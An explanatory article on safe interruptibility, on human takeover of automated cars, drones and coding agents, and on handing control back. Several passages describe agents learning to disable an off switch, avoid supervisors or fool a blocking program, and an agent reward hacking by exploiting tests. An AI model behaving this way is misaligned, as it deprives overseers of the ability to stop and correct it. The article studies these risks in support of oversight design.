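The label is still a poor guide for an engineer. Many versions of Q-learning add up the actual rewards from several steps before they use an estimate, which usually speeds up learning. Leike and colleagues found that an agent with three-step targets soon learned to avoid the whisky, so they used one-step targets in their tests. In the off-switch example, a two-step target for the direct path would include the reward that follows the supervisor's halt, so it would average 5 and the agent would take the detour. To predict how an agent will respond to overrides, an engineer has to check which executed actions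 enter the target.

### Learning from somebody else's overrides

El Mhamdi and colleagues extend the problem to several agents with the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, Adam's in front of Bob's. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for driving too close to the vehicle ahead. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, because the penalty for doing so is smaller than the reward it loses when Adam brakes. Adam then can't brake safely if he needs to on a snowy road.

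Nobody ever overrode Bob's car. It learned from Adam's overrides, so making each car safely interruptible on its own would not be enough.

The original definition compares an agent with the best possible policy, but with several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by two conditions. Interruptions must not stop the agents from trying every action in every state. Given the current state, actions and value estimates, the probability of each possible update must also not depend on how likely interruptions are.

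Q-learning agents meet both conditions if each one explores enough, observes all the other agents' actions, and learns values for combinations of actions. The computation this requires grows quickly with the number of agents.

Agents that learn only about their own actions are misled when a supervisor overrides another agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. The second agent prefers 1 but chooses at random 20% of the time, so it plays 0 in 10% of rounds. When the first agent plays 0, it earns a point 10% of the time. If a supervisor forces the second agent to play 1 in 90% of rounds, the first agent earns a point only 1% of the time when it plays 0. It therefore learns a lower value for 0 than it would without the supervisor.

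The remedy is to signal every agent whenever any agent is interrupted, and to drop those steps from the training data. Masking overridden steps in a single agent's training update is a similar idea. With many agents, dropping steps can waste a lot of experience. If each of 20 drones independently had a 5% chance of being overridden at every step, only about 36% of steps would remain (0.95²⁰).

Engineers also have to choose carefully which steps to drop. El Mhamdi and colleagues' proof works because an interruption depends on the situation and the chosen action, not on how the step turned out. If engineers dropped every step that ended in a particular state, the agents would learn that this state cannot be reached.

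Even when agents meet both conditions, interruptions can make some situations more common in training than others. If several stable patterns of behaviour are possible, this imbalance may influence which one the agents settle into.

### When a person rescues the task

Developers usually want a robot to learn from human corrections. HiL-SERL, for example, stores corrections with both its demonstrations and the robot's own experience, according to Lin and colleagues. This creates a credit assignment problem. Suppose a robot grips a latch badly, a person takes over and locks it, and the robot receives 1 point for success. An ordinary critic assigns a high value to the bad grip because success followed it.

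Recording the executed action doesn't help, because the bad grip was the robot's own action. Q-learning can make the problem worse, because it values the situation after the bad grip by the best action available there. That action may be the person's skilful correction, even if the robot cannot yet perform it.

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) penalize a robot when a person intervenes. The step just before the person takes over gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The robot receives no reward for the task itself and learns only to avoid interventions.

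RLIF is based on the idea that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitated the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, whereas a car that learned to avoid interventions would keep out of such situations. In simulated tests, RLIF performed two to three times as well on average as the best variants of DAgger, which train a policy to copy the corrections. The advantage was larger when the simulated expert was less skilled.

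*TORL-VLA* (2026) keeps the task reward but stops credit from flowing back past a takeover. It trains a robot arm with touch sensors to put a cup into a tight holder, close a latch and place an egg without breaking it. The arm acts in chunks of ten small movements, which last half a second. An ordinary critic learns from every success, including rescued ones. A second, "intervention-censored" critic uses this target:

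y = R − c × m + (1 − m) × γᴷ × Q(next chunk)

R is the reward collected during the chunk, K is the number of movements in it, and c is a penalty, set to 1. The variable m is 1 if the robot controlled most of this chunk and a person controlled most of the next, and 0 otherwise. When m is 1, the last term disappears, so nothing that happens after the takeover can raise the value of the chunk before it. In the full formula, this term also disappears when an attempt ends. The robot still learns to imitate the person's corrections.

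The table below shows the value each method would give the robot's last action in three simple cases, assuming no discounting and no further interventions.

| What happens next | Ordinary critic | RLIF | Censored critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A person takes over and succeeds | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| The robot does nothing and nobody steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary critic does not distinguish a rescue from a real success. RLIF does distinguish them, but it gives an idle robot the same score as a successful one, so it depends on supervisors stepping in when nothing is happening.

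In tests of the latch-locking stage, the censored critic gave an average value of 0.07 to ordinary chunks and −1.00 to chunks just before a takeover. The ordinary critic barely distinguished the two, with averages of 0.33 and 0.25. These figures come from the training data, so they show that the critic learned its targets, but not that it can predict takeovers in new situations.

The censored critic also seems to have reduced the need for help. Over the last 50 training attempts, people controlled 18% of steps with it and 25% without it, and 40% of attempts had no intervention, compared with 12% without it. In the final tests, the robot closed the latch in 29 of 30 attempts with the censored critic and 26 of 30 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

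RLIF and *TORL-VLA* both assume that people intervene when the robot has done something wrong. But a person may step in only after progress has stalled, when the robot's latest action is no worse than usual, so the penalty falls on the wrong action. RLIF can pass some of the penalty back to earlier steps, because a low value in one state lowers the values of the actions that led there. Unnecessary takeovers are harder to deal with because the robot made no mistake.

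### When an agent should learn from an override

An agent that learns to avoid interventions is, by definition, not safely interruptible. In the off-switch example, RLIF would value the direct path at −0.5 and the detour at 0, so the agent would disable the switch. RLIF would ignore any task reward lost by taking the detour. Even if the supervisor halted the agent only once in a thousand times, the detour would still have the higher value. A supervisor could prevent this by also stepping in whenever the agent approached the button.

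This risk is small on a laboratory bench, because a robot arm folding a towel has few ways to influence its supervisor. Bob's car had an easy way to do so, and a software agent with access to its own monitoring system might have many.

Whether an agent should learn from an override depends on the reason for it. A robot stopped because it was about to break an egg should change its behaviour, but one carried in from the rain should not. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct and that interruptions have nothing to do with the task. RLIF assumes instead that interruptions are the best available evidence of what the task requires. A drone's pilot will override it for both kinds of reason, and a log that records only who was in control does not show which kind applied.

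A falling override rate is hard to interpret without a separate measure of success, because it could mean that the agent has improved or that it has learned to avoid its supervisor. In the experiments of *EXPO-FT* (2026), people intervened often at the start of a robot's training, and the rate of intervention fell to zero as the robot learned to complete its task. The robot's success at the task shows that it improved.

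### Human intervention in Atari games

An early experiment also showed how much work human intervention takes. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn Atari games without making a single catastrophic mistake. A person watched the agent play for four hours and blocked dangerous actions. The researchers then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the blocking.

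When the catastrophes were simple, this arrangement prevented all of them without affecting what the agent learned. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent failed because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old lessons as it learns new ones. After the agent learned to avoid a disaster, it stopped encountering examples of it and eventually made the mistake again.

Four hours of human labour is manageable for a simple game, but Saunders and colleagues calculated that harder environments would need an infeasible amount, partly because some dangers are rare. If a blocking program needs 1,000 examples of a hazard that comes up once an hour, somebody has to watch for 1,000 hours.

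Langlois and Everitt note that in some of these experiments the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the blocking program. This is the same problem as the off switch, except that the agent got past its supervisor by exploiting the program's errors instead of pressing a button.

### From small tables to large networks

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to agents that store a separate value for each state and action. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so an update for one state changes its estimates for others. If overrides keep sending a drone to the same few positions, the network may fit those positions well and others badly. El Mhamdi and colleagues raise this concern and leave it to future work. They suggest training more often on experience from long after the last interruption.

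Small networks have behaved as the theory predicts. Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms on the off-switch puzzle, using networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions. A2C, an actor-critic method, learned to press the button. Rainbow's result depended on a small change to the program, which made it learn from the action executed during an interruption instead of the one the agent had proposed.

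A2C is the more relevant of the two for many current systems because it is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly. The drone in Conrad and colleagues' simulation is also trained with a policy-gradient method, and most language-model agents learn in a similar way. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, on a task in which the executed action tended to have a low probability under the policy. REINFORCE behaved differently from the other four methods they tested, and they did not work out why.

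There is therefore no proof that a language-model agent trained this way will ignore interruptions. If people or monitors stop it during training and this lowers its score, training will tend to favour whatever makes stops less frequent. That could be better work or work that looks better to the monitor.

Language-model agents can also respond to overrides without further training, because an interruption becomes part of the text the agent reads and can affect its next action. The agent may also have learned about shutdown from documents in its training data. The theory of safe interruptibility covers only what an agent learns from its own rewards and interruptions.

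Complete indifference to interruptions is not always desirable, either. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that is shut down every night at 2 a.m. for an hour. It should not resist the shutdown, but it should prepare so that the shutdown disrupts its task as little as possible. A software agent that ignored the schedule might start moving a database at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong leave this problem open and suggest it may need a completely different solution.

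## Can a person notice a problem and take over in time?

An override that comes too late protects nobody, whatever the agent might have learned from it. A supervisor can prevent harm only if

t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act + t_delay < t_harm

The first four terms are the times the person needs to notice a problem, identify it, choose a response and carry it out. The term t_delay is the communication delay, and t_harm is the time from the first sign of trouble until the harm becomes irreversible.

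Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second towards a light aircraft that approaches at 60. If the aircraft appears on the remote pilot's screen at a distance of 1,200 metres, the two will meet in 15 seconds. The drone needs five seconds to turn out of the way, so t_harm is ten seconds. A pilot who takes three seconds to notice the aircraft, three to understand its course, one to decide and one to act needs eight seconds. A radio link with a half-second delay each way adds one more second, which leaves one to spare. If the delay is two seconds each way, the pilot is two seconds too late.

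The agent keeps making decisions while the person takes over. At ten decisions a second, it makes 50 during a five-second takeover. If the policy has gone wrong, any of them may make the problem worse, and the person takes control of a different situation from the one they noticed. The person may also lose time before reacting. Participants in the Q-OIL study tended to step in only after the robot's progress had stalled.

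If a software agent waits for approval before deleting a file, a person has as much time as they need to notice a problem and take over. But a drone keeps moving while it waits, so the person has limited time to respond.

### How long drivers take

Most of the evidence on takeover time comes from cars that can drive themselves but sometimes need the driver to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total, nearly all of them in driving simulators. It measured takeover time from the warning, or from when the hazard appeared if there was no warning, to the driver's first action, such as braking or steering.

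The studies provided 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Much of the variation comes from differences in the task. Drivers who only had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while those who received a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds.

Some studies compared two conditions directly. The table shows the average difference each change made.

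| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Driver is holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic is present | +0.49 s |
| Driver is doing a hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
| Car gives a warning | −0.58 s |
| Driver has already taken over once | −1.00 s |
| Warning uses sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

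The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five studies or fewer. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers are much slower to take over when they are holding a phone than when they are watching a film on a fixed screen. According to Zhang and colleagues, moving the arms back to the driving position takes longer than perceiving and processing the warning. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices when an urgent takeover is possible.

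Drivers take over faster when the situation is more urgent. In a statistical model that held other conditions fixed, the estimated takeover time was 2.15 seconds in a highly urgent situation and 3.43 seconds in one with low urgency. But several studies found that drivers with little time responded quickly and then braked or steered dangerously hard. Takeover time is also measured only up to the driver's first input, when the car may still be heading for the obstacle.

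### Why the average is the wrong design figure

If a car gave every driver the average takeover time, many would respond too late. Takeover times are also skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists results from an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which young drivers in heavy traffic took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17. If those times followed a log-normal distribution, a common model for skewed data, about 44% of drivers would take longer than 3.52 seconds, about 11% longer than five seconds, and 1% longer than seven. A fleet that requested a thousand such takeovers a day and allowed seven seconds for each would therefore have about ten late responses daily.

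Crashes come from the slowest responses, which are hard to infer from an average. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a driver asleep at the wheel. They found that conditions with a longer mean response time also tended to have a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so the mean gives some information about slow drivers. Still, they warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

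The published averages may also be too low, because they leave out participants who never responded. Most experiments also tested the same people repeatedly, and a driver who has just practised a takeover is about a second faster. Simulators could bias the results the other way, since a driver who faces no real danger has less reason to hurry. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported.

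Giving drivers more time helps, but they use some of it. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which found these averages for the most common time budgets:

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Increasing the time budget from three seconds to seven lengthened the average takeover by 1.9 seconds. Drivers who have time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take control. The measured time therefore reflects how quickly people choose to respond as well as how quickly they can. An engineer cannot assume that takeover time measured under one budget will stay the same under another, and a low average is a poor design target if drivers achieve it by not checking their mirrors.

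Liang and colleagues propose a budget with two parts:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to stabilise the car and complete a manoeuvre, and allows for errors in the prediction. Across ten of the reviewed studies, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds, for a total time budget of almost nine seconds. This may be too short, because in eight of those studies the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, and a longer one might have worked better.

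The recommended time budgets in their table range from five to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is common in experiments, although some researchers found that it left drivers with a poor understanding of the situation. The right budget depends on speed. One study judged seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 kilometres per hour but too long at 80.

A budget can also be too long, because a driver who gets a warning well before any visible problem may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which results improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time and then get worse. They describe this relationship only qualitatively, so a manufacturer can't use it to locate the peak. They favour budgets that adapt to the driver and the traffic, but the car must then predict takeover time before it issues the warning.

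The car also has to detect the problem early enough. At 120 kilometres per hour, the car travels 288 metres in the 8.65-second time budget. A radar with a range of 180 metres gives the driver only 5.4 seconds, even if the software recognises the hazard immediately.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its automated driving system was in control. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera facing the employee.

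| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian. The software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | The software classifies her as an unknown, stationary object. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "unknown". |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to "bicycle". |
| 1.5 | It changes back to "unknown". The software plans to steer around her. |
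| 1.2 | It changes to "bicycle", now in the car's path. The software registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without alerting the operator. |
| About 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software begins a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer. |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at about 39 miles per hour (63 km/h). |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

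The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

A driver had less time to act than the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the crash. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, so at about 45 miles per hour it needed roughly 22 metres to stop. To stop completely, a driver had to start braking hard within the first 52 metres, or about 2.6 seconds. That limit came a little over a second before impact, at about the moment the software registered an emergency, and the operator probably looked up after it had passed.

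Braking later could still have helped, because slowing the car gives a pedestrian more time to get clear. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its standard emergency braking. In the simulation, the braking activated 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour. Uber's system switched off Volvo's braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two could have interfered.

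Uber had added the one-second suppression period because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. In an emergency, the main safeguard was the operator, who had to notice the hazard without help from the car. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, which left far less time than the fastest average takeover took in the studies of Zhang and colleagues.

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

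The operator was trained and had completed the route 73 times with the automation in control. The NTSB treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that usually works. It also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars and for rarely checking recordings of operators' behaviour. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time.

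The crash is evidence about supervision rather than reinforcement learning, because the NTSB's explanation does not involve a policy trained on rewards. A car with a learned policy would have the same problem if it relied on an inattentive person and gave no warning.

### How attention and skill fade

Psychologists had described this problem decades before the Tempe crash. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a person watched for faults. Designers often automated these plants because they considered people unreliable, but left the same people to handle whatever the designers could not automate.

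Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its state. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer must act on much less information. A driver with seven seconds to take over may have time to find the brake pedal, but not to learn what they would have learned from watching the traffic for several minutes.

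Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. If one of the drone's motors slowly loses power, the policy may compensate so well that the flight looks normal until the motor can no longer produce enough thrust. The pilot then takes over a drone that is already hard to control.

Operators' skills fade over months of only monitoring. An experienced operator who once made a few well-timed adjustments may start to overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. Takeovers tend to happen when something unusual is wrong, so they take more skill than ordinary operation. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

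Practice in a simulator can preserve some of these skills, but it does not let a person check a faster computer in real time. The drone's computer makes ten decisions a second, so the pilot can judge only whether the flight looks acceptable overall. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge calls for a reliable automatic response. She argues that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

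*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to software agents and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using such an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission. Users develop what the paper calls approval fatigue, and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

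Supervisors then rely on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed the tests. Both save time, but a supervisor who relied on them would miss an agent that reward hacks by exploiting the tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, a tired supervisor who approves any confident summary rewards the agent for writing confident summaries. These summaries make careful checking less likely, so the supervisor approves more of them too easily, and the agent can exploit this to earn more reward. The loop follows from how training works, but the researchers present it as a risk and have not measured it in a deployed agent.

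One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects on people. Another objection is that better explanations would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation, and that a wrong explanation can mislead.

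The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than the evidence for lapses of attention. Some of the evidence for harm is users' own accounts, and one cited study measured brain activity in people who used a language model to write essays, which is a different task from supervising an agent. Lapses are easier to test because an experimenter can plant a dangerous action and see whether anyone stops it.

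### When the agent waits for approval

Anthropic ran such a test on Claude Code, its agent for writing software. By default, the agent used to ask for permission before running commands on the user's computer, and it waited until the user answered. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

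The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, which uses a separate model to review each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its success rate did not change with session length.

The testers added little to the automatic check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. If the two had erred independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. This suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to recognise, but only weakly, because the numbers are so small.

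In ordinary use, people approved 97% of requests to carry out single actions. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone does not prove that people were careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they do reject some requests. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and many of the rejected plans may have been safe but not what the user wanted.

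Many users had also removed some of the prompts themselves. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

The experiment has several limits. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results do not show whether a person who missed it would have caught the next. Part of the decline over a session could have occurred because testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic was also studying its own product and used the results to justify making the automatic check the default.

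Data from real use shows a similar pattern, but the comparison is less controlled. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. A model graded the sessions, and users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

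Most of the testers approved the dangerous command even though they had as much time as they wanted, which made t_harm effectively unlimited. A person needs enough time to take over, but also has to notice the problem. Replacing some approvals with other safeguards is a design question.

### One person, several agents

Supervising one agent can be dull and expensive, so operators often want one person to supervise several. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced a measure called fan-out, which estimates how many robots a person can handle:

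fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long the person can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to check the robot and give it new instructions.

If a drone can fly unattended for 270 seconds and each check takes 30 seconds, the fan-out, or the number of drones one pilot can manage, is 270 / 30 + 1 = 10. While one drone flies alone, the pilot has time to check the nine others. The "+ 1" is the first drone, which needs attention again just as the pilot finishes.

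Measured systems give similar numbers. *FleetScape* (2026), a system for supervising fleets of inspection drones, used pilot studies to estimate its fan-out. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Planning a new route took 51 seconds and manual control took 38, but half of the interactions were take-offs that needed only about five. Depending on how the other half divides between route planning and manual control, one person could supervise about nine to 12 drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one person commanded eight to 12 robots at once. In simulated searches by Olsen and Wood, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014).

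The basic formula leaves out the time drones spend waiting for the operator. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, distinguish three delays: the wait while the operator solves a drone's problem, the wait while the operator helps other drones, and the time the operator takes to respond to a new situation. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that the last delay alone cut the estimated number of vehicles per operator by 36%, even in a highly automated system. A similar cut would reduce the fleet of ten drones to six.

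Agents wait longer for help when more of them ask for it. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested three ways for a remote operator to guide automated vehicles that had stopped at road works. With all three, the average wait for a response rose with the number of requests. Waits were shortest when operators used a path-planning interface.

Fan-out is an average, so it works best when the agents need help at different times. In the example, each drone needs attention for 30 seconds out of every 300, or 10% of the time. If these periods are independent, when one drone in a fleet of ten needs help, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine does too (1 − 0.9⁹). In a fleet of five, the chance is still 34% (1 − 0.9⁴).

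Even an operator who is idle most of the time may have to deal with two problems at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person helping ten robot arms as they learn would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It notes that these averages don't limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long they can wait. For a drone on a collision course, a 30-second wait may use up all of t_harm.

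Problems with a shared cause are worse because they happen at the same time. If radio interference disrupts satellite navigation for ten drones at once, and each needs 38 seconds of manual control, the pilot won't reach the last one for almost six minutes. Drones that run the same policy also share its weaknesses. Unusual weather could cause problems for all ten within the same minute, and the pilot would have time to rescue only one or two.

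## Is it safe to hand control back to the agent?

After a pilot has steered the drone past a light aircraft, handing control back can create a new danger in either of two ways. The override leaves the drone somewhere its policy would not have taken it, perhaps pointing away from its destination and towards other traffic. It also changes the policy's memory, which keeps updating while the pilot chooses the turns.

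### Integrator wind-up and bumpless transfer

Control engineers know a simpler form of this problem. A cruise control compares a car's speed with the set speed and adjusts the throttle. Many such controllers also add up the error over time, so that a small but persistent error eventually produces a strong correction:

throttle = kₚ × error + kᵢ × (sum of the error over time)

The sum is a simple kind of memory, and it can go wrong when the throttle stops following the controller's commands, a problem engineers call integrator wind-up. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) simulate a car that reaches a hill so steep that the throttle hits its limit. The sum keeps growing while the car is below its set speed. When the car gets back to that speed 20 seconds later, the controller's command is still above full throttle, so the car overshoots and takes another 15 seconds to settle.

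The same thing can happen when a driver takes over and the controller keeps calculating in the background. Suppose full throttle is 1, kᵢ is 0.1, and the driver holds the car 2 metres per second below the set speed for 30 seconds. The stored term grows by 0.1 × 2 × 30 = 6, or six times full throttle, and the car surges when the driver hands back control.

A handback without such a jump is a bumpless transfer. Åström and Murray achieve it by comparing the throttle actually applied, u, with the throttle the controller would have chosen, u_c, and using the difference to correct the stored term:

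rate of change of the stored term = kᵢ × error + kₜ × (u − u_c)

With kₜ at 2, the controller's output in the example settles within 0.1 of the driver's throttle instead of drifting away by 6. *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes another method, which loads the recent manual commands into the controller's memory before the controller takes over. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a third option, a controller that calculates only changes to the current setting and so keeps no separate sum.

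Some controllers also estimate quantities they cannot measure, using their sensor readings and the commands they have sent. If a command did not take effect, the estimate will be wrong. Åström and Murray remedy this by giving the estimator the command that was actually applied.

These remedies work because engineers know what each stored number means and what it should be at handback. Nobody assigned a meaning to the numbers in the drone's memory, so engineers can't simply set them to the right values.

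### Matched flights with and without an override

Conrad and colleagues at Cranfield University built their drone simulation to study handing control back to the agent. The drone flies at 1.5 metres per second across a square 20 metres wide, shared with ten other aircraft, and makes ten decisions a second. It can track only the three nearest aircraft within 8 metres. It receives the distance and bearing of its destination for half a second, then goes without them for four seconds. A policy with no memory succeeded only about 10% of the time, even with just three other aircraft.

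Each test compares two flights with the same starting conditions and the same random seed for the traffic. The policy controls one flight throughout, while in the other a supervisor takes over partway and later hands control back. A 20-step override lasts two seconds, in which the drone flies 3 metres and can turn by up to 120 degrees.

Several programs take the supervisor's role. One has full information about the traffic and steers safely towards the destination. Another flies straight ahead, as a drone might if its radio link failed. A hostile one steers away from the destination and towards the nearest aircraft, but avoids an immediate collision.

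The researchers measure two kinds of harm, each as a share of all pairs of flights. A collision after handback counts if the matching flight without an override did not collide. A mission counts as lost if the overridden flight failed and the matching flight succeeded.

Long, unbroken overrides did the most damage:

| Overrides in one flight | Total steps overridden | Missions lost |
|---|---|---|
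| Four of 5 steps | 20 | about 30% |
| Two of 10 steps | 20 | 37% |
| Three of 10 steps | 30 | about 35% |
| One of 20 steps | 20 | 48% |

Three ten-step overrides did less harm than one 20-step override, although they took up more of the flight. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the policy partly repairs its memory whenever it regains control for a while.

The 48% is not typical of all two-second overrides. In a separate experiment that compared supervisors, 30% of missions with 20-step overrides were lost under the hostile supervisor and less than 15% under the fully informed one.

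These rates also leave out any missions that an override saved, and they include some losses due to chance. Suppose 75% of flights succeed with or without an override, and the two flights in a pair succeed or fail independently. About 19% of pairs would then count as lost missions (0.75 × 0.25). Chance losses of this kind can account for at most 25% of pairs, so a rate of 48% points to real harm.

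### Separating memory from position

An overridden drone differs from its twin in position and memory. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers repeated the flight without an override. At the point where handback would have occurred, they replaced the policy's memory with the memory from the overridden flight and left the drone's position and current observation unchanged.

This transplant raised the collision rate after handback by 4.6%. The paper does not specify whether this means percentage points, but it probably does, because the rate is a share of pairs. If so, that is about one extra collision in every 22 flights.

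The transplant shows that memory alone can cause collisions, but not how many it causes after a real handback. The transplanted memory came from a drone that had flown somewhere else, so it could cause errors even if it recorded the overridden flight perfectly. After a real override, the memory at least comes from the path the drone took.

Conrad and colleagues also examined the contents of the memory by training simple linear models to estimate facts about the flight from it, with a score of 1 for a perfect estimate. In flights without overrides, the models scored at least 0.80 for the drone's position and 0.72 for the distance to the nearest aircraft. After an override, the scores fell, especially for facts about earlier parts of the flight. The policy can work out its current position from new observations, but not where an aircraft was before it went out of range.

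Missions failed more often when more of this information was missing. The researchers sorted the flights into four groups by how far the scores had fallen. With the override, 39% of missions failed in the group with the smallest drop and 54% in the group with the largest. The link remained after they allowed for the drone's displacement, its heading error and its distance from the nearest aircraft. However, the network may still have stored the information in a form that a linear model cannot read.

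Feedback between the agent's actions and its observations helps to keep the disturbance going. When the researchers fed the same observations to the overridden policy and its twin after handback, the two memories gradually became more alike. They converged much less in simulated flights, where the altered memory led to a different turn, which led to different observations, which altered the memory again.

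### Telling the policy about the override

Erasing the policy's memory at handback made collisions more common. This removed whatever the override had distorted, but also the policy's record of traffic it could no longer observe. The policy could also have to fly for up to four seconds before it next received the position of its destination. Freezing or hiding the observations during an override did not reliably help either.

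The more successful approach was to tell the policy what had happened. The standard policy's observations include the drone's recent turns but not who chose them. Conrad and colleagues added two inputs: the turn the policy proposed at the previous step, and a flag that is 1 if a supervisor replaced that turn and 0 otherwise. They tested three ways to use this information:

- The dual-feature design processes the flight data and the override data separately, then combines them in a single memory.
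- The dual-memory design keeps a separate memory for each and combines them only when it chooses a turn.
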